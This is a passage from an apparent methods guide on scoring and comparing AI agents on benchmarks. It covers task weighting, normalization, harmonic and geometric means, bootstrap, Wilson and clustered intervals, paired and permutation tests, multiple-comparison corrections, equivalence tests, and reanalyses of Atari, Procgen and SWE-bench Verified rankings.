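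The same choice arises with groups of tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tests agents on modified Atari games and first averages scores across each game's variants, so that games with many variants don't dominate the combined score. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests how well agents organize scattered information, gives its three families of tasks equal weight regardless of how many tasks each contains.

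Thinkingbox-Bench has about 100 tasks in each business area, so Claude Opus 5 scores nearly the same whether tasks or areas are weighted equally (66.5% or 66.7%). Equal weighting is still a choice, and it can affect which model ranks first. Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.4 in four of the five areas and by 1.1 points overall, but GPT-5.4 leads by 18 points on bookings. If bookings made up slightly more than a quarter of the tasks instead of a fifth, with the other areas weighted equally, GPT-5.4 would be ahead. A hotel chain and an insurer could therefore reasonably choose different models.

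When a score has several components, combining them before or after averaging across tasks can change the result. *InfoOrgBench* calculates its structure score for each task and then averages, because multiplying the averaged components would estimate a different quantity. Suppose an agent scores 1 and 0 on two components in one task, and 0 and 1 in another. The product is 0 on both tasks, so the average score is 0, but the product of the component averages is 0.25.

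Some benchmarks replace the arithmetic mean with the *harmonic mean*, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Scores of 90, 90 and 30 have an arithmetic mean of 70 but a harmonic mean of 54, because a low score pulls the harmonic mean down more. How much this changes a ranking depends on how uneven each model's scores are. In *ATLAS* (2026), a test of 26 models on long documents, switching between the two means moved no model by more than three places. In *PRISM-VLM* (2026), which ranks 42 small models that process images and text, the switch moved some models by as many as ten places.

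### Putting tasks on a common scale

Normalization also weights tasks, because a task with a wide range of normalized scores has more influence on the mean. On Procgen, a set of 16 video games, researchers commonly divided each score by that of a standard algorithm, PPO. Agarwal and colleagues found that a few games then dominated the mean, and they recommend scaling each game's scores by its estimated lowest and highest possible scores instead.

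A few tasks can dominate the combined score, especially when scores have no upper limit. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) compared scoring methods on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests that ask for the best possible solution to an optimization problem. When scores were scaled linearly between a baseline and a human reference, two of the 40 contests (the top 5%) supplied 79% of the total score. On one contest, the raw scores differed by a factor of about 10,000.

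They prefer a logarithmic scale. If J is the agent's result, the score is:

log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)

Suppose the task is to speed up a program, and an expert made it four times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, an agent that doubles the speed scores 0.5 and one that makes the program 16 times as fast scores 2. On a linear scale, they would score 0.33 and 5. With the logarithmic scale, the top 5% of ALE-Bench tasks accounted for only 11% of the total score.

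Even with logarithms, a task's score can be extreme when the expert barely improves on the baseline. If the expert's speedup is only 1.001, an agent that doubles the speed scores 693. Dong and colleagues therefore cap each task's score at 3 and recommend leaving out tasks on which the expert hardly beats the baseline.

Averaging ratios can also give results that depend on which agent is the baseline. Suppose agent X finishes two tasks in one and four minutes, and agent Y takes two minutes for each. Y's times relative to X's are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so Y looks 25% slower. X's times relative to Y's are 0.5 and 2, so X also looks 25% slower. The *geometric mean*, the square root of the two ratios' product, is 1 either way. *fev-bench* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, uses the geometric mean because the ranking then doesn't depend on which model is the baseline. Evaluators can count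 wins instead, but adding a model to the comparison changes the others' win rates.

### Reducing a quantity to pass or fail

Many benchmarks measure a quantity and then keep only whether it reached a threshold. To test how much information this loses, Dong and colleagues rescored published runs of 145 models on ALE-Bench. They sorted the top ten into *tiers*, groups of agents whose order a benchmark cannot establish. The top ten formed three tiers under the official contest score, but only one when a run counted as a pass if it matched the median human contestant. Five models passed on 39 of the 40 problems, so the pass-or-fail score could barely separate them, although their underlying results still differed.

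The pass-or-fail score lost the differences among runs that beat the median human, which were nearly half of all runs. Giving partial credit to runs below the median human still left a single tier, while giving extra credit only to runs above it restored all three. With 40 problems the exact number of tiers is uncertain, but when Dong and colleagues redrew the problems at random, their graded score separated the top ten into at least two tiers 99.6% of the time, and the pass-or-fail score never did.

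Raising the threshold so that a run had to match the contest winner split the top ten of the newer models into two tiers, but 89% of the older models then scored zero on every problem, which left them tied.

Graded scores don't always separate agents better than counts of runs that pass a threshold. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, only 11% of runs beat the gold-medal standard. Counting medals sorted the agents into four tiers, compared with three for the graded score. A graded score's extra detail helps mainly when many runs pass the threshold comfortably.

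The passing threshold can also affect a ranking by pass^k, because one attempt just below it makes the whole set count as a failure. *Claw-Eval* (2026) counts a task as passed if its score reaches 0.75. Raising the threshold to 0.80 barely changed the ranking by pass^3 (a Kendall's τ of 0.93 with the original), but raising it to 0.90 lowered τ to 0.74, so about one pair of agents in eight changed order.

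### SWE-fficiency's harmonic mean

A benchmark can record a full measurement for each task and still lose most of the information when it averages them. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) gives agents 498 tasks in which they must make real software faster without breaking its tests. Each task's score is the agent's speedup divided by an expert's. If the expert made a program five times as fast and the agent makes it 1.2 times as fast, the agent scores 0.24. A patch that fails the tests counts as a speedup of 1, meaning no change, so it would score 0.2 on that task. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the task scores, with each task score set to at least 0.001.

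Ma and colleagues chose a ratio over a percentage of tasks solved because a ratio can show when agents surpass the experts, and they consider the harmonic mean the most suitable average for ratios of speeds. If every program took the same time after the expert's changes, the harmonic mean would equal the total running time with the expert's patches divided by the total with the agent's.

But slow programs contribute most to a total, so failures have the most effect on the score. Suppose an agent matches the expert on half the tasks and fails the other half, where the expert achieved a tenfold speedup. The harmonic mean is 2/(1 + 10), or 0.18. If the agent tripled the expert's speedup on the tasks where it succeeded, the harmonic mean would rise only to 0.19, while the geometric mean would rise from 0.32 to 0.55. An agent that matched the expert on 99 tasks and scored the minimum of 0.001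 on one would have a harmonic mean of 0.09.

Dong and colleagues rescored seven models on the 430 tasks where the expert's speedup was at least 1.2. The official score put all seven in one tier. Counting how often each model matched the expert gave four tiers, as did their logarithmic score, and giving partial credit up to the expert's level gave five. The official score covers all 498 tasks, so the comparison isn't exact, but the 68 extra tasks are unlikely to explain the whole difference. In the runs that Dong and colleagues rescored, 36% beat the expert, yet the best model in Ma and colleagues' results scores only 0.225, which could be misread as meaning that a typical patch achieves about a quarter of the expert's speedup.

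### Matching the aggregate to the question

The mean suits a user who wants to know how much an agent will achieve in total across many tasks like those in the benchmark. It is also the natural choice for pass-or-fail results, because the IQM of zeros and ones is 0 for any success rate p up to 25%, 1 for any rate from 75% up, and 2p − 0.5 in between. Agents with success rates of 76% and 100% would both get a perfect score.

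The IQM has clear advantages when a training method is tested on many games with few runs each, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still recommends it together with performance profiles. Patterson and colleagues agree that it makes sense for collections like Atari, where some games are trivial, others are nearly impossible, and either kind can distort an average.

The probability of improvement measures how often replacing one method with another would help, but not by how much, so it needs a mean or IQM beside it. The optimality gap fits cases where reaching a standard matters and exceeding it doesn't. The choice between pass@k and pass^k depends on whether someone can check the work and discard failures. A programmer with good tests can benefit from a high pass@k, whereas a customer-service agent that changes real accounts needs a high pass^k.

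The main objection to robust aggregates such as the IQM is that they may discard the scores that matter. Patterson and colleagues found rare, catastrophic failures of the DQN algorithm in nearly every environment they tried. On Lunar Lander, some trained policies flew away, and on Cliff World, a few learned to jump off the cliff at the start of every episode. Dropping those runs gives a steadier number but leaves out the algorithm's worst defect. Patterson and colleagues warn against adopting the IQM merely because it needs fewer runs.

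In *SUN* (2026), which compares methods for exploring mazes and other environments, one variant ranked second by IQM but fifth by the median of task means. It had collapsed on some seeds in the two hardest mazes. The task means included those collapses, while the IQM trimmed them away. *SUN* treats this as a reason to prefer the IQM, since the IQM describes typical performance. But the risk of a collapse may matter more to someone choosing a method that they will train only once.

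Agarwal and colleagues suggest reporting the mean of the lowest quarter of scores alongside the IQM. Their performance profiles also show poor runs, because a method that collapses in 5% of runs has at most 95% of its scores above the level of a collapse. Neither is enough for failures that are both rare and harmful, which need a separate count of failures and attempts.

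## Putting confidence intervals on scores and differences

### What "±" can mean

Hy4-Preview's three runs on Accelerate Bench averaged 35.8%, with a standard deviation of 3.87 points. A paper could truthfully print that result in at least three ways:

| Printed result | Number after the "±" | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 35.8 ± 3.9 | Standard deviation between runs | 3.87 |
| 35.8 ± 2.2 | Standard error of the average | 3.87/√3 |
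| 35.8 ± 9.6 | Half-width of a 95% t interval | 4.30 × 3.87/√3 |

Without a label, a reader can't tell which of these the "±" means, and the largest is more than four times the smallest. A reader who mistakes the standard deviation for a 95% half-width gets an interval that is less than half the correct width with three runs, but about five times the correct width with a hundred.

The label should also state what varied: evaluation runs, training runs or tasks. Miller recommends printing the standard error in parentheses below each score, together with the number of questions. An interval does not reflect variation from anything the evaluator held fixed. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) notes that the choice of prompt, judge and temperature adds variation that more questions do not reduce. Messing (2026), as cited in *A Calibrated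 Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If the reported standard error is half the true one, an interval labeled 95% contains the true value only about 67% of the time.

### Redrawing runs and redrawing tasks

A plain average has a simple formula for its standard error, and Miller considers a bootstrap unnecessary for one with many questions. Medians and interquartile means have no such simple formula. The bootstrap handles them by treating the observed scores as a stand-in for all the scores the agent could have produced. The rliable software library, which Agarwal and colleagues released with their paper, uses a stratified version:

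1. Arrange the scores in a table with one row for each of the M tasks and one column for each of the N runs.
2. In each row separately, draw N scores at random with replacement. A row of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 might become 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2.
3. Calculate the aggregate, such as the IQM, from the M × N redrawn scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000 repetitions for aggregates and 2,000 for performance profiles.
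5. Sort the results and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the 95% interval.

This is called a *percentile* bootstrap because the interval's ends are percentiles of the redrawn results. Redrawing more times makes the percentiles more exact but adds no evidence about the agent.

Every redraw includes every task, so the method treats the tasks as fixed. Its interval shows how much the result might vary if someone repeated the runs on the same tasks. With one run per task, each task has only one score to draw, so every redraw is identical and the interval has zero width, however much the agent's scores vary between runs.

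A task-clustered bootstrap draws M tasks with replacement and keeps all of each task's attempts together. Some tasks may appear twice in a sample and others not at all, so the interval includes uncertainty about which tasks the benchmark happens to contain. When Agarwal and colleagues resampled 55 Atari games as well as the runs, the intervals became much wider, because algorithms score very differently on easy and hard games.

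For DeepSWE-preview's ten runs on 500 software problems, the stratified bootstrap would roughly reproduce the earlier figure of ±0.9 points for these tasks, and the task-clustered bootstrap would roughly reproduce the ±3.1 points for similar new tasks. Treating the 5,000 attempts as independent, a common mistake, gives ±1.3 points, which is too wide for a claim about these tasks and much too narrow for one about similar new tasks.

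### Why three runs give intervals that are too narrow

With three scores from one task, or three total scores, a bootstrap redraw picks the lowest score all three times with probability (1/3)³, or 3.7%. Since this is more than 2.5%, the lower end of a 95% percentile interval is the lowest score, and likewise the upper end is the highest. For Hy4-Preview, this interval runs from 32.7 to 40.2, which is only 39% as wide as the t interval of 26.2 to 45.5.

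If each of the three scores is equally likely to fall above or below the true average, all three fall on the same side a quarter of the time. The bootstrap interval then misses the true average, so its coverage is 75% instead of 95%.

Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, gives two reasons for the narrowness. The bootstrap treats the n observed scores as the whole population, so it divides their squared deviations by n instead of n − 1. This shrinks the standard error by a factor of √((n − 1)/n). The percentiles also correspond to a multiplier of about 1.96, whereas a t interval uses a larger one because the standard deviation is itself an estimate. For roughly normal scores:

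bootstrap width / t width = √((n − 1)/n) × 1.96/t

| Runs | √((n − 1)/n) | t | 1.96/t | Relative width | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.816 | 4.30 | 0.456 | 37% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.894 | 2.78 | 0.706 | 63% | 85% |
| 10 | 0.949 | 2.26 | 0.866 | 82% | 90% |

For the average of a few runs, the t interval is a better default than the bootstrap. People often choose the bootstrap for small samples and the t interval for large ones, which Hesterberg calls backward. He also describes two improved bootstraps. The *expanded percentile* interval uses more extreme percentiles, such as the 0.1st and 99.9th for five runs. The *bootstrap t* estimates the multiplier from the redraws, and it had the most accurate coverage overall in his simulations.

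With three runs, neither more extreme percentiles nor the bootstrap t improves the bootstrap interval. The average of a resample can't fall outside the range of the observed scores, so more extreme percentiles don't widen the interval. The bootstrap t fails because one resample in nine contains the same score three times, which makes its standard error zero.

The t interval is less accurate when scores have a long tail on one side. In Hesterberg's example of a strongly lopsided distribution, it needs about 5,000 observations before the miss rate on each side comes within a tenth of the intended 2.5%. Trained policies that occasionally collapse have a long tail of low scores, so a sample without a collapse can easily give an interval entirely above the true average.

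### Ten runs or a hundred

Agarwal and colleagues tested the stratified bootstrap on DER, one of the Atari 100k algorithms. They trained it 200 times on each of 26 games and treated the results of all 200 runs as the true values. They then drew 10,000 smaller sets of runs and counted how often the 95% interval contained the true value (its coverage). For the median and the IQM over all 26 games, coverage was good with about ten or more runs per game but too low with three. For the mean score on a single game, coverage was below 95% on many games even with 30 runs.

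Pooling helps because the uncertainty in each game's standard deviation largely averages out over 26 games, which makes the multiplier of 1.96 nearly correct. The factor √((N − 1)/N) remains because the bootstrap understates the variance of every game. For the mean of many similar tasks, this alone would reduce coverage to about 89% with three runs, 92% with five and 94% with ten, which fits their results. With three runs, multiplying the interval's width by √(3/2), an increase of 22%, corrects this.

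Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) reached a much less favorable conclusion in *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small, fast-running problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. From those results they drew 1,000 artificial experiments at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds per algorithm-problem pair, and calculated percentile bootstrap intervals.

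| | Agarwal and colleagues | Jordan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms tested | One | Eight |
| Tasks | 26 Atari games | 14 small problems |
| Score | Median, mean and IQM on a fixed human scale | Mean of ratios to other algorithms' scores |
| Test | One interval contains its true value | All eight intervals contain theirs at once |
| Runs needed | About 10 | 50 to 100 or more with equal weights |

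The figure for equal weights is uncertain because the paper gives it as 50 in one place and 100 in another.

Jordan and colleagues required all eight intervals to be correct and adjusted the confidence level to allow for this. They divided the 5% error rate by 112 (8 algorithms × 14 problems), which gives each interval a nominal confidence of 99.96%. If the intervals were accurate at that level, at most 0.4% of experiments would have a miss among the eight. With few seeds, more than 5% did, so the bootstrap's error was much larger than the test's strictness can explain.

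Two features of the design probably made it harder for the bootstrap to give accurate intervals. Each end of a 99.96% interval depends on about the two most extreme of 10,000 redraws, where the bootstrap is least accurate. The scores are also divided by other algorithms' averages, which are themselves uncertain, whereas the Atari scale is fixed. Jordan and colleagues chose the mean over the IQM because the mean includes the runs that went badly.

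With ten runs per game on a benchmark like Atari 100k, a reader can take an interval for one algorithm's IQM roughly at face value. That does not extend to intervals for single games, and the check covered only one algorithm. Jordan and colleagues' result is a reason to distrust a complete ranking of several algorithms by average score when it rests on a few dozen seeds. Ten seeds may still be enough for a sound comparison of two clearly different algorithms, and in their tests a well-separated group needed fewer seeds than a close one.

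They also tried *adversarial* weights, which are calculated so that no algorithm can come first merely because the weights favor it. With these weights, the intervals were reliable with little more than ten seeds, but they were so wide that finding the best algorithm could take 1,000 seeds or more. They conclude that rigorous benchmarking is often impractical and that researchers should add experiments that explain how an algorithm works. In their survey of 144 reinforcement-learning papers from the 2022 NeurIPS conference, 91% compared performance and 35% included such an experiment.

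Their example concerns exploration in a small grid of four rooms. One method rewards the learner for visiting rarely seen states, and another starts it in those states. Over 100 trials, starting in rarely seen states improved the policy across more of the grid, though no method came close to the best possible policy everywhere. A benchmark score would have shown which method earned more reward but not where each one learned to act well. A researcher developing an algorithm can make better use of a small budget with such experiments, but a buyer cannot use them to determine which of two finished agents succeeds more often.

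### Intervals for success rates

When each attempt passes or fails, the usual interval for a success rate p̂ from n attempts is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). It relies on the *central limit theorem*, by which averages of many independent results tend towards a normal distribution. If every attempt succeeds, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the interval has zero width. An agent with a true success rate of 99% has a 37% chance of passing all of 100 tasks, and whenever it does, the interval wrongly excludes 99%.

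Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals miss the true success rate. For each test size, they simulated 200 test sets at each of 100 true success rates drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The usual 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval instead.

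The *Wilson interval* contains every rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from p instead of p̂. Solving for p, with z = 1.96, gives:

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²) ] / (1 + z²/n)

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses exact probabilities. Its lower end is the success rate that would produce a score at least as high as the observed one 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the success rate that would produce a score at least as low 2.5% of the time. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is often wider than necessary.

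| Successes | Usual interval | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 55% to 105% | 49% to 94% | 44% to 97% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 83% to 100% |
| 0 of 256 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.48% | 0% to 1.43% |

The last row comes from *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (Anand, Wang and Du, 2026), which tested simple programs whose success rates could be calculated exactly. One program performed eight operations in random order. In one type of task, four of the operations had to come before the other four, which a random order achieves with probability 1/70, or 1.43%. The program had a 2.5% chance of failing all 256 tasks of this type, and it did.

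Anand and colleagues bootstrapped the program's average success rate over four types of task. The program always succeeded on one type and failed every attempt at the other three, so every resample averaged 25% and the interval had zero width, missing the true average of 25.37%. A bootstrap can't draw successes that aren't in the data. The Wilson interval for the 256 failures on one of those three types does include that type's true success rate of 1.43%, and the Clopper–Pearson interval includes it by about 0.002 percentage points.

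Bayesian intervals start from a *prior*, an assumption about which success rates are plausible before the test. Bowyer and colleagues assume that all rates from 0 to 100% are equally likely, update this prior on the results, and take the middle 95% of the resulting distribution. In their main simulations, they drew the true rates from the same prior, which favors the method because it guarantees correct coverage on average. When they drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian interval's coverage was generally still at least as good as the usual interval's.

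All of these intervals require independent attempts. They suit many attempts at one task, or one attempt at each of many tasks drawn from a larger pool, but not ten attempts at each of 500 tasks counted as 5,000 independent attempts.

### Tasks that come in groups

Attempts at one task are related, and so are questions about the same passage or repairs to the same software project. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors* for such tests. If sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the average over n questions, the squared standard error becomes:

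SE² = (ordinary SE)² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. If an agent tends to do well throughout one group and badly throughout another, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If questions in the same group are no more alike than questions in different groups, the products roughly cancel.

For Anthropic models, accounting for clustering increased the standard error by 10% on RACE-H, a test of reading comprehension. On DROP, which has many questions per passage, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which asks each of 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. If questions come in groups of m with an intraclass correlation of ρ, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With m = 10, MGSM's increase implies a ρ of about 0.28.

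Clustering works poorly with only a few groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a bootstrap that redraws whole groups. For 100 mathematics problems, the groups were templates, each producing many versions of a question with different names and numbers. The 95% interval contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. For 40 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified, grouped by code repository, it contained the true score 91% of the time with eight repositories, 82% with four and 53% with two. With one repository it never did, because every redraw contained the same tasks.

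Ignoring the groups can be worse. When the 100 mathematics problems came from ten templates, an interval that treated them as independent covered the true score only 51% of the time. Qiu estimated ρ from other results and widened the ordinary interval by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). This raised coverage for success rates to 93–98%, even for the 40 tasks from a single repository. The correction was not enough for pass@16, where coverage was 76% with ten templates.

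SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 tasks from only 12 repositories. The ±3.1-point interval for DeepSWE-preview assumes the tasks are independent, so it would be too narrow for a claim about software from other repositories.

### Paired differences

If agents A and B attempt the same M tasks, the evaluator can subtract their scores task by task. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be their scores on task i, each averaged over any repeated runs, and let dᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ. The average of the dᵢ is the gap between the agents, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the dᵢ divided by √M. The variance of a difference shows why this helps:

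Var(gap) = [ Var(aᵢ) + Var(bᵢ) − 2Cov(aᵢ, bᵢ) ] / M

An unpaired comparison omits the covariance term, which is positive when both agents tend to do worse on the same tasks. If the scores have equal variances and a correlation of r, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − r. In an example with r = 0.5, Miller says pairing cuts the variance by a third and calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, but his formula gives a cut of a half and 727 questions.

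Suppose A solves 330 of 500 tasks (66.0%) and B solves 306 (61.2%), in one run each. Both solve 270, A alone solves 60 and B alone solves 36. The unpaired standard error is 3.0 points, so the 95% interval for the 4.8-point gap runs from −1.2 to 10.8. In the paired calculation, dᵢ is 1 on 60 tasks, −1 on 36 and 0 on the rest. The standard error of its mean is √[(96/500 − 0.048²)/500], or 1.9 points, so the interval runs from 1.0 to 8.6. Only the paired interval excludes zero, which is evidence that A is better at tasks like these.

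When a claim is only about the released tasks, the tasks are fixed and pairing has no task variation to cancel, so the evaluator can compare the total scores of the repeated runs using a t interval. When tasks come in groups, the clustered formula applies to the differences dᵢ instead of the scores.

### Overlapping intervals

Two agents' scores can differ significantly even when their 95% confidence intervals overlap, so requiring the intervals to be separate, as readers often do, is too strict. Suppose both scores have the same standard error, SE, and are independent. Each interval extends 1.96 SE from its score, so the intervals separate only when the gap between the scores exceeds 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 SE. The gap has a standard error of √2 × SE, so it is significant at the 5% level once it exceeds 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 SE. Any gap between 2.77 and 3.92 SE is therefore significant even though the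 intervals overlap.

Requiring that two intervals not overlap means using a significance level of about 0.6% instead of 5%. With paired scores and a correlation of 0.5, the gap needs to exceed only 1.96 standard errors, half of what the overlap rule requires. Jordan and colleagues used overlap to count how many algorithms might be the best, which is one reason they needed so many seeds.

When two algorithms' confidence intervals overlap, Agarwal and colleagues recommend calculating an interval for the difference between their scores. With five runs, they estimated that one version of DrQ beat DER by 0.01 to 0.21 in median score. For SPR's lead over DrQ, the interval was −0.09 to 0.18.

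### Permutation tests

A permutation test shuffles the agents' labels to see how often chance produces a gap as large as the observed one. This works because the labels are arbitrary if the two agents behave identically. The test does not assume a normal distribution.

The shuffling must match the design. For independent runs, the evaluator shuffles the agent labels among the runs. Five runs per agent allow 252 arrangements, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. For shared tasks, the evaluator randomly swaps the two agents' results within each task, keeping repeated attempts together. In the example of 500 tasks, only the 96 tasks that exactly one agent solved can affect the gap. If the agents were equal, each of these tasks would be equally likely to favor either one, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 60 to 36 would be about 0.02.

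A permutation test, which shuffles runs between two agents, tests whether their scores have the same distribution, not just the same average. It can mislead about averages when one agent's scores vary much more than the other's, particularly if the agents have different numbers of runs.

### Comparing many agents

A table of eight agents contains 28 pairs. If all eight are equally good and their scores are independent and normal, the highest and lowest differ by 2.85 SE on average, which is more than the 2.77 SE needed for a single planned comparison to be significant. About half of such tables would contain at least one "significant" difference.

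The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. It works because the chance of at least one false positive is at most the sum of the separate chances (Boole's inequality). With 28 comparisons, each needs a p-value below 0.0018, which raises the required gap from 2.77 to 4.42 SE. *Holm's method* is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/28, the next with 0.05/27, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

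The number of comparisons depends on whether the developer chose them before seeing the scores. A developer who decides in advance to compare a new agent with seven rivals makes seven comparisons, but one who looks at the table first and then tests the most striking gap has implicitly made all 28 possible comparisons among the eight agents.

Pairing can recover much of the statistical power lost by correcting for multiple comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six language models on 1,497 shared questions in 14 subjects, using a single statistical model for all the scores. When only two language models are compared, this method reproduces Miller's paired and clustered formulas. The paper concludes that claims about which of two models ranks higher hold up only if the analysis includes both pairing and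 a correction for multiple comparisons. The Python library *evalci* (2026) offers paired, clustered and multiple-model comparisons.

### "Not significant" does not mean "equal"

A nonsignificant result is compatible with no difference, but it may be just as compatible with a large one. In the experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, SPR's lead over DER was not significant with 5 to 15 runs but became significant with more. They advise against dividing results into significant and nonsignificant, partly because even a trivial difference becomes significant with enough data. An interval for the difference shows how large and how small it could plausibly be.

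To show that two agents are practically equal, an evaluator needs an *equivalence test*. They choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within it. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.

Suppose the equivalence margin is 2 points and each agent's standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points. With ten runs each, the 90% interval is the observed gap plus or minus 1.2 points, so a gap of 0.5 would show that the agents are equivalent on these tasks. With three runs each, the half-width is 2.6 points, and even identical averages would not show equivalence.

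*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets its equivalence margins in advance this way. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any apparent difference is a false alarm.

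## Checking which published rankings survive reanalysis

The top score on a leaderboard usually overstates the agent's true score, because an agent is more likely to rank first when it has a lucky run. Suppose ten equally good agents each complete one evaluation run, and scores are normally distributed between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest score will be, on average, 1.54 standard deviations, or about 2.3 points, above the true score that all ten share. It will also be an average of 0.8 points above the second-highest score and 4.6 above the lowest. If all ten ran again, the same agent would have only a one in ten chance of coming first.

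The excess grows with the number of agents, to 3.1 points for 30 equal agents and 3.8 for 100. It shrinks with more runs, to 1.0 point if each of the ten agents' scores is the average of five runs. The excess is largest when the leading agents are close. An agent that is far better than its rivals comes first regardless of luck, so its score has almost no excess.

### Reversed, tied or unresolved

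When a reanalysis fails to confirm a published lead, the result is one of the following:

- **Reversal.** The lower-ranked agent comes out ahead. This often happens by chance when two agents are close, so it is strong evidence against the published order only if the new gap is itself significant.
- **Tie.** An equivalence test shows that any difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance.
- **Unresolved comparison.** The data are compatible with either agent being better, perhaps by an amount that matters.

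Many papers describe agents as "statistically tied" when the comparison is only unresolved. Even equal scores don't establish a tie. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top two agents on SWE-bench Verified each solve 396 of the 500 problems. Both solve the same 378, and each solves 18 that the other misses. The gap is zero, but its standard error is √36/500, or 1.2 points, and the 95% interval for similar tasks runs from −2.4 to 2.4 points. An equivalence test uses the 90% interval, which extends just under 2 points on either side of zero. The two agents would therefore barely count as tied with a margin of 2 points, and the comparison would be unresolved with a margin of 1.

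### Reinforcement learning rankings in 2021

Agarwal and colleagues rechecked published claims on several collections of tasks. Their strongest evidence comes from running each of five algorithms 100 times on Atari 100k. Two of these, DER and OTR, adapt an older algorithm called Rainbow to learn from little data. The published medians, from five runs each, had put OTR ahead. The 100 runs suggest the opposite order, although Agarwal and colleagues say only that DER "may in fact be better". This illustrates how misleading a median from five runs can be. The published lead of another algorithm, CURL, over DER came instead from a different scoring protocol.

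On the other benchmarks they had far fewer runs, so they could show that a claim lacked support but rarely that it was false. On the full Atari benchmark, where each algorithm trains for 200 million frames per game, M-IQN's developers had reported a higher median than Rainbow's, but the 95% intervals overlap heavily. Two intervals can overlap somewhat even when the difference is significant. But M-IQN's bootstrap interval is too narrow because it came from only three runs per game, and a correct one would overlap Rainbow's even more.

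The ranking on this benchmark also depended on whether the scores were combined using the median or the IQM. For some pairs, a single number was not enough to rank the algorithms because their order changed with the score level. IQN, which M-IQN builds on, seemed better than Rainbow at reaching more than twice the human score but worse at reaching lower scores.

In the DeepMind Control Suite, algorithms learn to move simulated bodies. Agarwal and colleagues compared nine algorithms on six tasks. The developers of eight had claimed to beat at least one of the others. Agarwal and colleagues resampled the runs 200,000 times and recorded how often each algorithm took each rank. Most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had supposedly beaten, which leaves many of the reported improvements unproven. Agarwal and colleagues go further and conclude that many are spurious, but a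 small real improvement measured with few runs would look much the same.

On Procgen, several algorithms had only a 50% to 70% probability of improvement over the earlier algorithm that their developers claimed they beat. For UCB-DrAC, which its developers claimed was better than PLR, the probability was 40% to 50%, which does not support the claim.

A probability of 60% can still reflect a real improvement. With normally distributed scores on a single game, it corresponds to a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. By the power formula, detecting a difference that small on one game takes about 120 runs per algorithm, but each algorithm had ten.

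### Neighbours on SWE-bench Verified

Language-model benchmarks often have hundreds of tasks, but the leading agents are also closer together. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu and colleagues) compared the 29 pairs of neighbouring agents in the SWE-bench Verified top 30, using results from July 2026. It applied *McNemar's test*, which counts only the tasks that exactly one of the two agents solved. For single pass-or-fail runs, this is the same as the permutation test on shared tasks. No pair differed significantly, and the smallest p-value was 0.545. The test also could not distinguish agents up to five ranks apart.

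At the median, neighbours in the ranking had different results on 61 tasks, and their scores differed by one task. For the difference in scores to be significant, those 61 tasks would have to split at least 39 to 22, a gap of 17 tasks or 3.4 points.

The 61 differences also show that these agents are fairly consistent between runs. If one agent's scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, two of its runs would differ on about 112 tasks. Assuming independent attempts, 61 differences imply that the two agents' standard deviations average at most 1.1 points. Among ten equally good agents with that standard deviation, the winner's score would still be 1.7 points too high on average.

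Dong and colleagues sorted the leaderboard's agents into tiers, using results from September 2026. They work down the ranking as follows:

1. The agent with the highest score leads the first tier.
2. Each agent below joins the current tier unless it is significantly worse than that tier's leader.
3. An agent that is significantly worse starts a new tier and becomes its leader.

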